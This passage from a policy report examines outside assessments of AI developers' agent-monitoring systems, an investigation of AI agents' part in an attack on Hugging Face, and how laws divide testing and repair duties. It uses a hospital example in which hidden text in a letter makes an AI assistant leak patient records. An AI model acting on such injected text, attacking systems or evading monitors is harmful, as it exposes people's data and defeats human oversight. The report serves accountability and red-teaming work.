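Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries deal with similar problems when inspectors visit nuclear plants, banks, slaughterhouses and drug factories. Banks that the European Central Bank inspects must provide a lockable room, and the inspectors have read-only access to the relevant systems. For international nuclear inspections, the host state must consent to each inspector and may send someone along, and inspectors go only to agreed points within a facility. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

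Escorts, vetting and company-owned laptops don't show that an assessment is a sham. The comparison with bank examiners is less helpful on independence. An examiner doesn't need the bank's invitation, and the bank can't end the inspection because it dislikes the questions. AI developers that host assessments voluntarily can decide whether to invite assessors and can end an assessment for that reason.

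### Two assessments at OpenAI

Outside assessors investigated the Hugging Face attack after it happened. BeSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of the opening of the investigators' report, names two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, according to the magazine Mother Jones.

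The investigators could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data they received, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited. But they could not query the main model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The transcripts that the investigators checked and quoted therefore deserve more trust than any claim about how common a behaviour was across all the records.

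The report's first lines state that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

The second assessment was a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August and tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The news outlet CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. It also reports that someone accompanied them on site and that they worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". The researchers found several new vulnerabilities.

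OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Both said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI told the assessors that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the patches. The wording also doesn't rule out unpatched vulnerabilities elsewhere. This case is a little better documented than most of the findings the Belfer Center traced, because OpenAI acknowledged the assessment and said it had acted on it. But OpenAI's response probably wouldn't qualify under the Belfer Center's rules, since the public can't see which safeguard changed.

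Keeping the details of the vulnerabilities secret was reasonable, but it is much harder to see what OpenAI gained by stopping the assessors from saying whether it had redacted anything.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic hosted the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, that Anthropic had since patched some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. Publication was restricted here too. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some of the researcher's colleagues at METR saw even a redacted version.

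METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions. In a review of a later report, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Anthropic still writes the reports, but an outside organization has seen the redacted material. METR's list of publications shows that it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report in October and November.

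The agreement with the widest access concerns the breaches during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Both terms compare well with those of the Hugging Face investigation, which focused mainly on a single week. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, which is encouraging, but any extension still requires both sides to agree.

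### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

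The terms differ considerably. The terms in the table come from Transluce's announcement of its own agreement and from passages by OpenAI and Apollo quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
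| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

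Transluce published its conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce more access, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

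Transluce has editorial control over the public version, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The second restriction is more serious because it would cover a model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendencies in such a model, it could tell the board's committee, but not the public or other companies whose servers the model might attack.

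Apollo's contract with OpenAI limits what it can publish from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful assessor would want confirmation anyway, but OpenAI will learn from the request that someone has talked to Apollo.

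### The dispute over control

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the group that discovered the German wiki posts, objects that the assessments are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Apollo, for instance, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging service where employees talk to each other. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

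Thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step and thinks the four organizations are good choices, but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who saw outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access after Altman's promise and asked colleagues why this was necessary. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired Balesni and two others, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who know about them may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

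Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of its subject. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader objection that evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and that treating assessors inside those companies as normal could lead to capture, in which the assessors come to serve the companies' interests. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

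OpenAI responds that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, the company's head of frontier assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

The security argument also has some merit. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they got no sensitive information, but a developer could still reasonably want to keep its training data off an evaluator's computers.

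But secrecy and security justify only some of the restrictions, such as requiring company laptops, checking what leaves the building and making assessors wait before joining a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strong enough rules of this kind, an assessor could be less of a risk than an employee who can move straight to a competitor. It is less obvious why protecting trade secrets should require barring an approved and vetted assessor from speaking to an engineer whom OpenAI hasn't selected, as long as the assessor can't publish those secrets.

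OpenAI's strongest reply is the argument about learning from pilots, because the terms have improved. The summer pilot involved two researchers for three weeks, and they couldn't disclose redactions. Apollo will have six people for four months and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI hasn't said when access will reach the level Altman promised. The only scheduled expansion is Transluce's second assessment in early 2027, and its details aren't final.

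### Terms that outsiders can check

If an assessor's contract is public, readers can learn most of what they need to know from five of its terms, since they can't observe whether the assessor felt free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

The first is payment. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating who pays from who evaluates, with intermediaries handling the money. Transluce partly achieves this by refusing payment, but an assessor who hopes for deeper access in 2027 still has a reason to stay on good terms with the host. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, so assessors may be able to do without developers' fees, but then they should disclose their donors. Goodfire looks the least independent of the four. Its main audience is the company's own researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire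 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The choice of questions matters just as much, because a company can get an accurate and favourable report by having outsiders examine only its best safeguard. Assessors can expose this by publishing what they proposed alongside what the company accepted. In a similar case, METR had published a proposal for assessing alignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Charnock and colleagues would go further and require developers to give assessors any information they request or tell them the specific reason for refusing.

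Assessors' publication rights need a deadline, and the developer shouldn't be able to cancel publication. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, but they also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, as a way to make companies more willing to take part. Such clauses could make the published reports misleading as a group, even if each one is accurate. Suppose ten companies host assessments, four of the assessments turn up something alarming, and those four companies withdraw. The public would then see only six reassuring reports. If companies won't take part without exit clauses, the contract should at least let the assessor announce that the company withdrew.

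Redactions are the easiest term to fix. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the assessor would say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. OpenAI has accepted this arrangement before, so it is clearly workable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such statements are more credible when a second reader sees the full text, as METR does for Anthropic's own reports. For Transluce's report, the second reader will be a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than having no second reader, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

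Retesting is the term most often missing. A contract could let assessors return after the repairs, repeat their attacks and publish the result. They could report, for example, that seven of nine repairs held, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment partly for this reason, and want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and its progress on them. An assessor with access to the repair records could also check whether the developer had fixed any of the unanswered findings in the Belfer Center's count without saying so.

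Even a report published on ideal terms would cover only what the assessors examined. Kalkar and colleagues stress that a finding about one version and use of a system shouldn't automatically be applied to another. If assessors inside the company that trained the railway's model confirmed that the company's monitoring worked, the railway would know more about the company but would still have to find out whether its own chatbot reveals passengers' travel dates.

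## Arguments about who should bear which responsibility

The railway may well think that testing its chatbot is the software firm's job, and the firm may disagree. Such disputes are hard to settle partly because people use "responsibility" for at least four things, and a company can have one without the others. The *duty to test* means looking for flaws. The *duty to tell* means passing a finding to people who can act on it or need to protect themselves. The *duty to repair* means removing the flaw or stopping it from doing harm. *Liability* means answering for harm that has already happened, usually by paying for it.

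Suppose a hospital uses an AI intake assistant that reads each referral letter, looks up the patient and emails a confirmation to the referring doctor. A software firm built the assistant on another company's model. A red team working for the hospital finds that text hidden from staff in a letter makes the assistant include other patients' records in its confirmation.

The table shows what each party could do about this. The column on what they can see largely follows BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper from the software industry's trade association.

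| Party | Can see | Can test | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, but usually not how customers use it | Whether the model tends to follow instructions hidden in documents | Train the model to ignore such instructions, for all customers at once |
| Software firm | Its own changes and connections, but not the original training or the hospital's daily use | The whole assistant, with invented patients | Limit the assistant to the record of the patient named in the letter |
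| Hospital | Who sends letters, how staff use the assistant and what patients complain about | The assistant with its own settings, if the contract allows it | Switch off automatic emails or have staff approve them |
| Red team | The attack and its results | Whatever the hospital has authorized | Nothing, though it can repeat the attack after a repair |

The leak could happen only because the model followed hidden instructions, the assistant had access to every record, and emails went out unchecked. Each of the three companies could have prevented it, but none of them could see all three conditions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal in AI supply chains.

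Fixing the flaw is also different from remedying the harm to the patients. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm: halting it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The hospital can halt the leak within minutes by switching off the emails, but nobody can fully correct it because the recipient has already seen the records. The remaining tasks are to compensate these patients and prevent harm to others, and different companies may be best able to do each.

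### Control, knowledge, cost and benefit

Most proposals for dividing the duties rely on one or more of four criteria: what each company contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. Reed and colleagues want regulators to consider all four.

*Control over the cause*, the most intuitive criterion, doesn't single anyone out here because removing any of the three conditions would have prevented the leak. Reed and colleagues point out that a failure can come from several choices that were each reasonable on their own. Giving the assistant access to every record may have seemed harmless to a firm that expected only hospital staff to write to it.

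*Knowledge of the risk* divides responsibility differently. The developer probably knows that its model sometimes obeys text in documents, while the hospital knows that strangers can send it letters. But if duties depend on what a company actually knows, then according to Reed and colleagues, a company that monitors its AI thoroughly produces evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. A better test would include what a company could have found out with reasonable effort. The software firm would then be responsible for a flaw that an afternoon of testing would have revealed, even if it never did that testing.

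A third criterion gives the duty to whoever can *prevent the harm at the lowest cost*. Suppose the developer would have to spend $1 million to train its model to ignore hidden instructions, while a software firm could restrict access to records for $5,000 per product. If 40 products have the flaw, their makers can fix all of them for $200,000. Above 200 products, fixing the model is cheaper, provided it works equally well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue on similar efficiency grounds in *Regulating AI Agents* that safeguards against prohibited content and the reproduction of sensitive training data belong in the model, because otherwise every downstream firm would have to build overlapping safeguards. The answer is less clear for the hospital's flaw, because training may only make the attack less likely to succeed, whereas blocking the assistant's access to other patients' records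 prevents it from revealing them.

The fourth criterion, *benefit from the activity*, holds that it is fair for whoever profits from a risky product to bear its costs as well. The developer earns fees, the software firm sells licences and the hospital saves staff time, so all three would owe something. This is a reasonable basis for sharing the compensation, but it is little help in deciding who should test or repair the product, since a company can profit from a product without having access to its code.

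These criteria can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. The software firm can make a reliable repair at the lowest cost, but it may be the smallest of the three and unable to compensate thousands of patients. The developer may have the most money and know the most about the model but not know that a hospital uses it. The hospital can stop the leak fastest but may understand it least.

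### Developers or deployers

The usual argument for placing most duties on developers is that they know the model. Developers make critical early decisions, have privileged knowledge for disclosures and documentation, and may be best able to manage certain risks, according to the summary of public comments in the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). One commenter, SaferAI, wanted AI labs to carry out red teaming, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Participants in a Singapore discussion, reported by Norhashim in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, said that developers are often best placed to make systemic changes after a systemic failure.

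How much responsibility a developer bears depends partly on what its model is compared to. The Singapore participants compared developers to suppliers of raw materials, who answer only for the general quality of what they sell, and to makers of components, whose design choices affect the final product. If a model is a component, an injured consumer might be able to trace responsibility back to its developer. The component comparison seems to fit the hospital's model better, because the developer's training affects whether the model follows hidden instructions and the software firm can't easily inspect that training.

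Another comparison was with universities, which aren't responsible for what their graduates do. It works less well because a graduate, unlike a model, can answer for their own actions.

The main objection is that developers can't foresee every use. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some risks arise only after a firm has connected a model to particular tools in a particular environment. The developer of the hospital's model could have tested it on documents with hidden instructions, but couldn't have known that this assistant would email strangers. If the developer had to pay for the harm from every such combination, it might forbid hospitals to use the model.

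Others would therefore put most duties on deployers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the operators of algorithms rather than their developers, because operators "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". The hospital, for example, decided to let software read and answer letters from outside. Reed and colleagues also want the organization that uses an AI system to remain primarily responsible to its regulator, but they would also regulate the organization's suppliers.

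Holding the deployer responsible has a practical advantage for patients, who know the hospital but have probably never heard of the other two companies. Hopkins and colleagues describe how support desks can pass an injured person between companies, each plausibly blaming another. A patient who can claim from the hospital avoids this.

But deployers often can't fix the problems they are held responsible for. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that small businesses serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, and argues that they need a way to report problems to the supplier who can fix them. In the example, it makes sense for the hospital to answer to its patients and then recover money from whoever could have prevented the leak. If the hospital also had to fix the problem itself, it would have to either switch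 off the assistant permanently or have staff check everything it sends.

### Roles or capabilities

BSA proposes giving developers, integrators and deployers duties that suit their roles. It argues that companies could then carry out their duties, customers would be better protected and the rules would be workable. Privacy law already makes a similar distinction between companies that decide how to use personal data and those that process it on their behalf.

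This is sensible, but BSA speaks for the software industry, and its examples are uneven. It says the deployer is best positioned to understand the use, arrange human oversight, review outputs, receive complaints and assess conditions that affect performance. It says only that the developer of a foundation model could describe issues with the model's design and training. A law based on these examples would leave the hospital with most of the continuing work.

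Assigning responsibility by role can also leave gaps. Suppose the software firm bought a tool that converts letters into plain text, and the tool passes on words that staff can't see. Removing those words in the tool might be the easiest repair. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that makers of tools for AI agents often fall outside the main roles in the EU's AI Act, so rules based on those roles may place no duties on them.

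The alternative is to assign responsibility according to what each company can do. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers voluntary guidance, mainly for developers. Under its rule, a company takes on a task if it has information or capability "sufficient for constructive action", or substantially more than others in the supply chain. An opportunity to develop the capability also counts, so a company can't avoid a task merely by declining to learn how to do it.

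Developers' responsibilities include running tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, taking precautions against foreseeable misuse, and giving downstream companies information. Downstream companies should study their own use of the model, request any information they lack, and tell the developer about serious flaws that could affect others. A company that substantially changes a model should also consider the guidance for developers.

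The rule gives a fairly clear plan for the hospital. The developer tests the model with documents that contain hidden instructions, the software firm tests the complete assistant, and the hospital tests its own settings. When the red team finds the leak, the hospital switches off the emails and informs the software firm the same day. The firm restricts access to records and tells the developer, which can warn other customers and begin work on the model. The red team then repeats its attack.

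This rule works better than one based on roles when a company's size or skills are unusual for its role. A hospital chain with 50 engineers would have to do more than a rural clinic, though both are deployers. But the rule is vague about what counts as "sufficient", and several companies can qualify for the same task. They could each wait for the others unless a contract or regulator names one to go first. The rule is also about managing risk, so it doesn't settle who compensates the patients.

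NTIA likewise favours shared responsibility, in which developers tell deployers about intended uses and deployers report back changes and actual effects. This exchange is probably the least controversial part of the debate, but it often fails in practice.

### Limited sight and one-sided contracts

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models a supply chain as a graph. Each point is a component, such as a model or a dataset, with an arrow to every component built from it. A company may know about components only up to *m* steps away. If *m* is 1, the hospital knows about the assistant's maker but not the model underneath or the tool that reads the letters.

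Components beyond that distance can interact without the company's knowledge. For example, two suppliers may have trained on the same data, which can make the finished product overconfident about cases like those in the data. A downstream company can also lose control through an irreversible upstream change, meaning one where nothing the company can change would restore the earlier behaviour. If the developer updates the hospital's model, the software firm may be unable to get the old behaviour back. The duty to tell should therefore cover updates as well as flaws.

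Companies also withhold information. Reed and colleagues give commercial confidentiality as one reason, but add that a supplier may not know it has created a risk. Asking for information by contract helps only if the buyer knows what to ask for. The hospital might request the developer's test results on medical accuracy but not think to ask about hidden text.

Contracts can make matters worse by moving the loss away from the company that could prevent it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody exploits the flaw, and a leak would cost $2 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, far more than the $5,000 the software firm would spend on the repair. But if the contract limits the firm's liability to $30,000, its expected loss is only $3,000 a year. Over a single year the firm saves money by leaving the flaw alone, while the hospital faces an expected loss of $197,000. The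 hospital could offer to pay for the repair, but only if it knew about the flaw, so a limit on liability does the most damage when the firm has no duty to tell the hospital.

Such terms are plausible because buyers often have few alternatives. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues describe non-negotiable terms in which model providers disclaim responsibility, leaving their customers with the regulatory and reputational risk. According to Norhashim, the Singapore participants discussed models sold "as is" on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, though law on unfair contract terms sets some limits. Gardhouse and colleagues see a precedent in ordinary software, where American suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had no practical control over the risk.

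Buyers can negotiate better terms when they have a regulator's support. Banks answer directly for failures and bias in their AI systems, so some have negotiated specific terms with developers. Britain's financial regulator requires firms that outsource work to make sure their suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A health regulator could set similar requirements, which would strengthen a single hospital's position when negotiating with a large developer.

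Insurance could also pay the patients if the software firm can't. But it works best when insurers understand the risk, and the Singapore participants worried that insured companies might become less careful. An insurer could reduce that problem by requiring a red team's report before setting a price.

### Models that nobody can recall

The duties change again if the developer has released the model openly for anyone to download and run. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer then effectively can't retire systems that others have built on it. The same is true if somebody steals the model and publishes it.

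In the hospital's case, the developer might not know that the software firm has a copy. If the developer released a repaired version, the firm would have to install it, test it and make sure nothing else had changed. If the firm had gone out of business, the hospital would be left with a flawed assistant and nobody to update it.

Some people conclude that developers of open models should bear less responsibility. Open-source licences commonly limit their liability, and the Singapore participants thought that access to a model's inner workings could reduce that liability further, because the buyer can examine the model too. With this access, the software firm can test the model without the developer's permission, change it and keep an old version running for comparison, so it makes sense for the firm to take on more of the testing and repair after release, if it has the skills.

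But the developer's duty to test before release becomes more important, because it can't control every copy afterward. Barrett and colleagues recommend staged release or controlled access even for developers who plan to publish a model eventually. This gives testers time to find serious flaws while the developer can still withdraw the model. Testers would probably catch a general weakness to hidden instructions this way, though not the software firm's decision to give the assistant every patient's record.

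### When the assistant becomes an agent

Suppose the hospital upgrades the assistant to an agent that can book appointments, order scans and get help from other AI systems. Reed and colleagues distinguish *goal autonomy*, which stays with the human user, from *solution autonomy*, which the agent has. The hospital might set the goal of preparing a patient for surgery, and the agent might search a relative's records for hereditary illnesses, a step that no person at any of the three companies chose.

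This weakens arguments based on control over individual actions, but the companies still control what the agent is able to do. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards isn't enough, and that users should restrict its scope by technical means. The software firm and the hospital would therefore share responsibility for the agent's permissions, while the developer would be responsible for the model's general tendencies. Microsoft, which supplies AI, funded this research, and that makes the paper's support for regulating suppliers somewhat more persuasive.

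Reed and colleagues also propose an interim standard that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A receptionist who found a note in a referral letter asking for other patients' records would refuse, so the hospital's assistant clearly fails. The standard is easy to understand, and experts in the relevant profession can judge the result. It is less useful for deciding which company is responsible, because it doesn't show whether the model, the permissions or the hospital's settings caused the failure.

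Gardhouse and colleagues are more concerned about whether the responsible party has the means to act. A hospital can't fulfil a duty to supervise an agent if it can't see what the agent is doing or stop it. The software firm should at least provide readable logs and a reliable way to halt the agent, and the hospital should assign someone who knows how to use them.

Even good logs may not be enough when agents deal with each other. The referring doctor's agent might write the letter and copy into it the hidden text from a document it read elsewhere. The hospital would see a letter from a trusted clinic, and the clinic would see an ordinary referral. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already collect under the AI Act in a central body, such as the EU's AI Office. If 30 hospitals reported similar leaks, the office could look for a shared model or tool, which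 no hospital could identify from its own records.

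## What laws, codes and lawsuits assign to each party

The law already gives some of these duties to particular companies. As of December 2026, most of the new duties fall on companies that train the largest models. The software firm and the hospital have fewer, and several of theirs don't apply yet. In the table, "provider" is the EU AI Act's term for a company that supplies either a model or a finished system.

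| Duty | Who has it | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model adversarially and reduce its risks (AI Act) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Offering the model in the EU | Continuous, since August 2025 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Report serious incidents (AI Act; deadlines from its Code of Practice) | The same provider | Learning that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | The same |
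| Prevent fake intimate images and child abuse material, and correct reported misuse (AI Act) | Provider of an AI system | The system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce them | Since 2 December 2026 | None named | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Report a dangerous high-risk system and stop using it (AI Act) | Deployer | Reason to think the system is dangerous | Without undue delay, from December 2027 at the earliest | Provider and national authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
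| Report critical safety incidents (California, SB 53) | Developer of a frontier model | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents (New York, RAISE Act) | Large developer | Learning of the incident | 72 hours, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
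| Compensate injured people (EU Product Liability Directive) | Maker of the product or of a defective component | A defect causes injury or certain other damage | Victims usually have three years to sue | The injured person | Full compensation, no fine |

### Providers and deployers in the EU

In the hospital example, the AI Act treats the developer as the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm as the provider of an AI system and the hospital as a deployer. A company that commissions an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, so the railway could be both the provider and the deployer of its chatbot.

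The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that every provider of a general-purpose model must supply technical documentation to companies that build on the model and to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. The software firm can therefore expect to learn about the model's limitations. The hospital can't claim the same documents from the developer because it isn't building on the model.

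Most of the Act's rules for finished systems apply only to *high-risk* ones. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the justice system. Many AI agents don't meet either condition. The railway's chatbot almost certainly doesn't, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that functions such as user assistance and convenience are not safety functions. The hospital's assistant probably doesn't either, as long as it only looks up patients and confirms referrals. The Act's testing rules for systems would then apply to neither product, even though both can leak personal data.

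For high-risk systems, the Act does require the provider to choose metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. The system must also withstand inputs designed to make it fail. The testing requirement is close to what Feffer and colleagues asked organizers to do before an exercise, although the provider still picks its own thresholds.

The Omnibus postponed these rules beyond the original Act's dates because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in other products. Deployers' duties to supervise high-risk systems, and to suspend and report dangerous ones, take effect on the same dates.

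### When a customer becomes a provider

A company can acquire a provider's duties without building the system. Under the rule reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a deployer, importer or other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the hospital started using its intake assistant to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, it would become the provider once the postponed rules apply, because emergency triage is on the high-risk list. It would then have to test the system for that purpose. The software firm would have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* summarizes, but the firm can avoid this duty by stating clearly beforehand that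 customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A hospital that ignored such a statement would have to meet a provider's duties while knowing very little of what a provider knows about the system.

A firm that puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system counts as the system's provider, but the two companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. A software firm adapting a model to referral letters would use a tiny fraction of this, so the developer would remain the model's only provider. The test is easy to apply, but it does not measure danger,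 since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests.

### Testing the most capable models

The strictest duties in the Act apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55, reproduced in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

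Article 55 requires a test and some response to it, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way.

The Code comes closer to requiring a result. Each signatory defines in advance how much systemic risk it will accept and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit. Because signatories set their own limits, two of them could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the Code.

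The Code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, also requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception may matter in practice because few organizations can do this work.

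After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against them for testing it or publishing what they find. Evaluators must meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure policy, but that policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are the closest EU rules come to the safe harbour and fixed disclosure date that researchers have proposed. They cover only evaluators looking at systemic risk, so they don't apply to someone testing the railway's chatbot for biased refund advice.

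The Code requires a company to define clearly, internally, who oversees its management of systemic risks, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The Future of Life Institute's index found no defined decision-making authority in the published documents of xAI, which has signed this part of the Code. The Code doesn't require companies to publish who holds each role, so this finding doesn't prove a breach.

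The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A provider has two days to make a first report if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, a signatory, identified its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. It is debatable whether that deadline applied, because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was a commercial product.

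### The ban on fake intimate images

The Omnibus also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Unusually, the ban includes a duty to act on reports of misuse. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

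A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. According to the European Parliament and Council, the safeguards must reliably prevent the output and "correct observed or reported misuse, including circumvention". They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

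A finding can therefore trigger a legal duty to repair. If a researcher shows a company how users get around its image filter, the company can't treat the report as a customer service matter. The word "reproducible" gives the company some protection against a single lucky success, but the explanation doesn't specify how many successes in how many attempts would be enough. Whether a finding qualifies could easily depend on whether the chance of success is measured on one try or over 50. Explanatory passages like these guide courts but don't bind them.

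The duty depends partly on how a company distributes its system, including through open-source release. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system intending to make such material, not if it produces the material by accident.

### Product liability from this month

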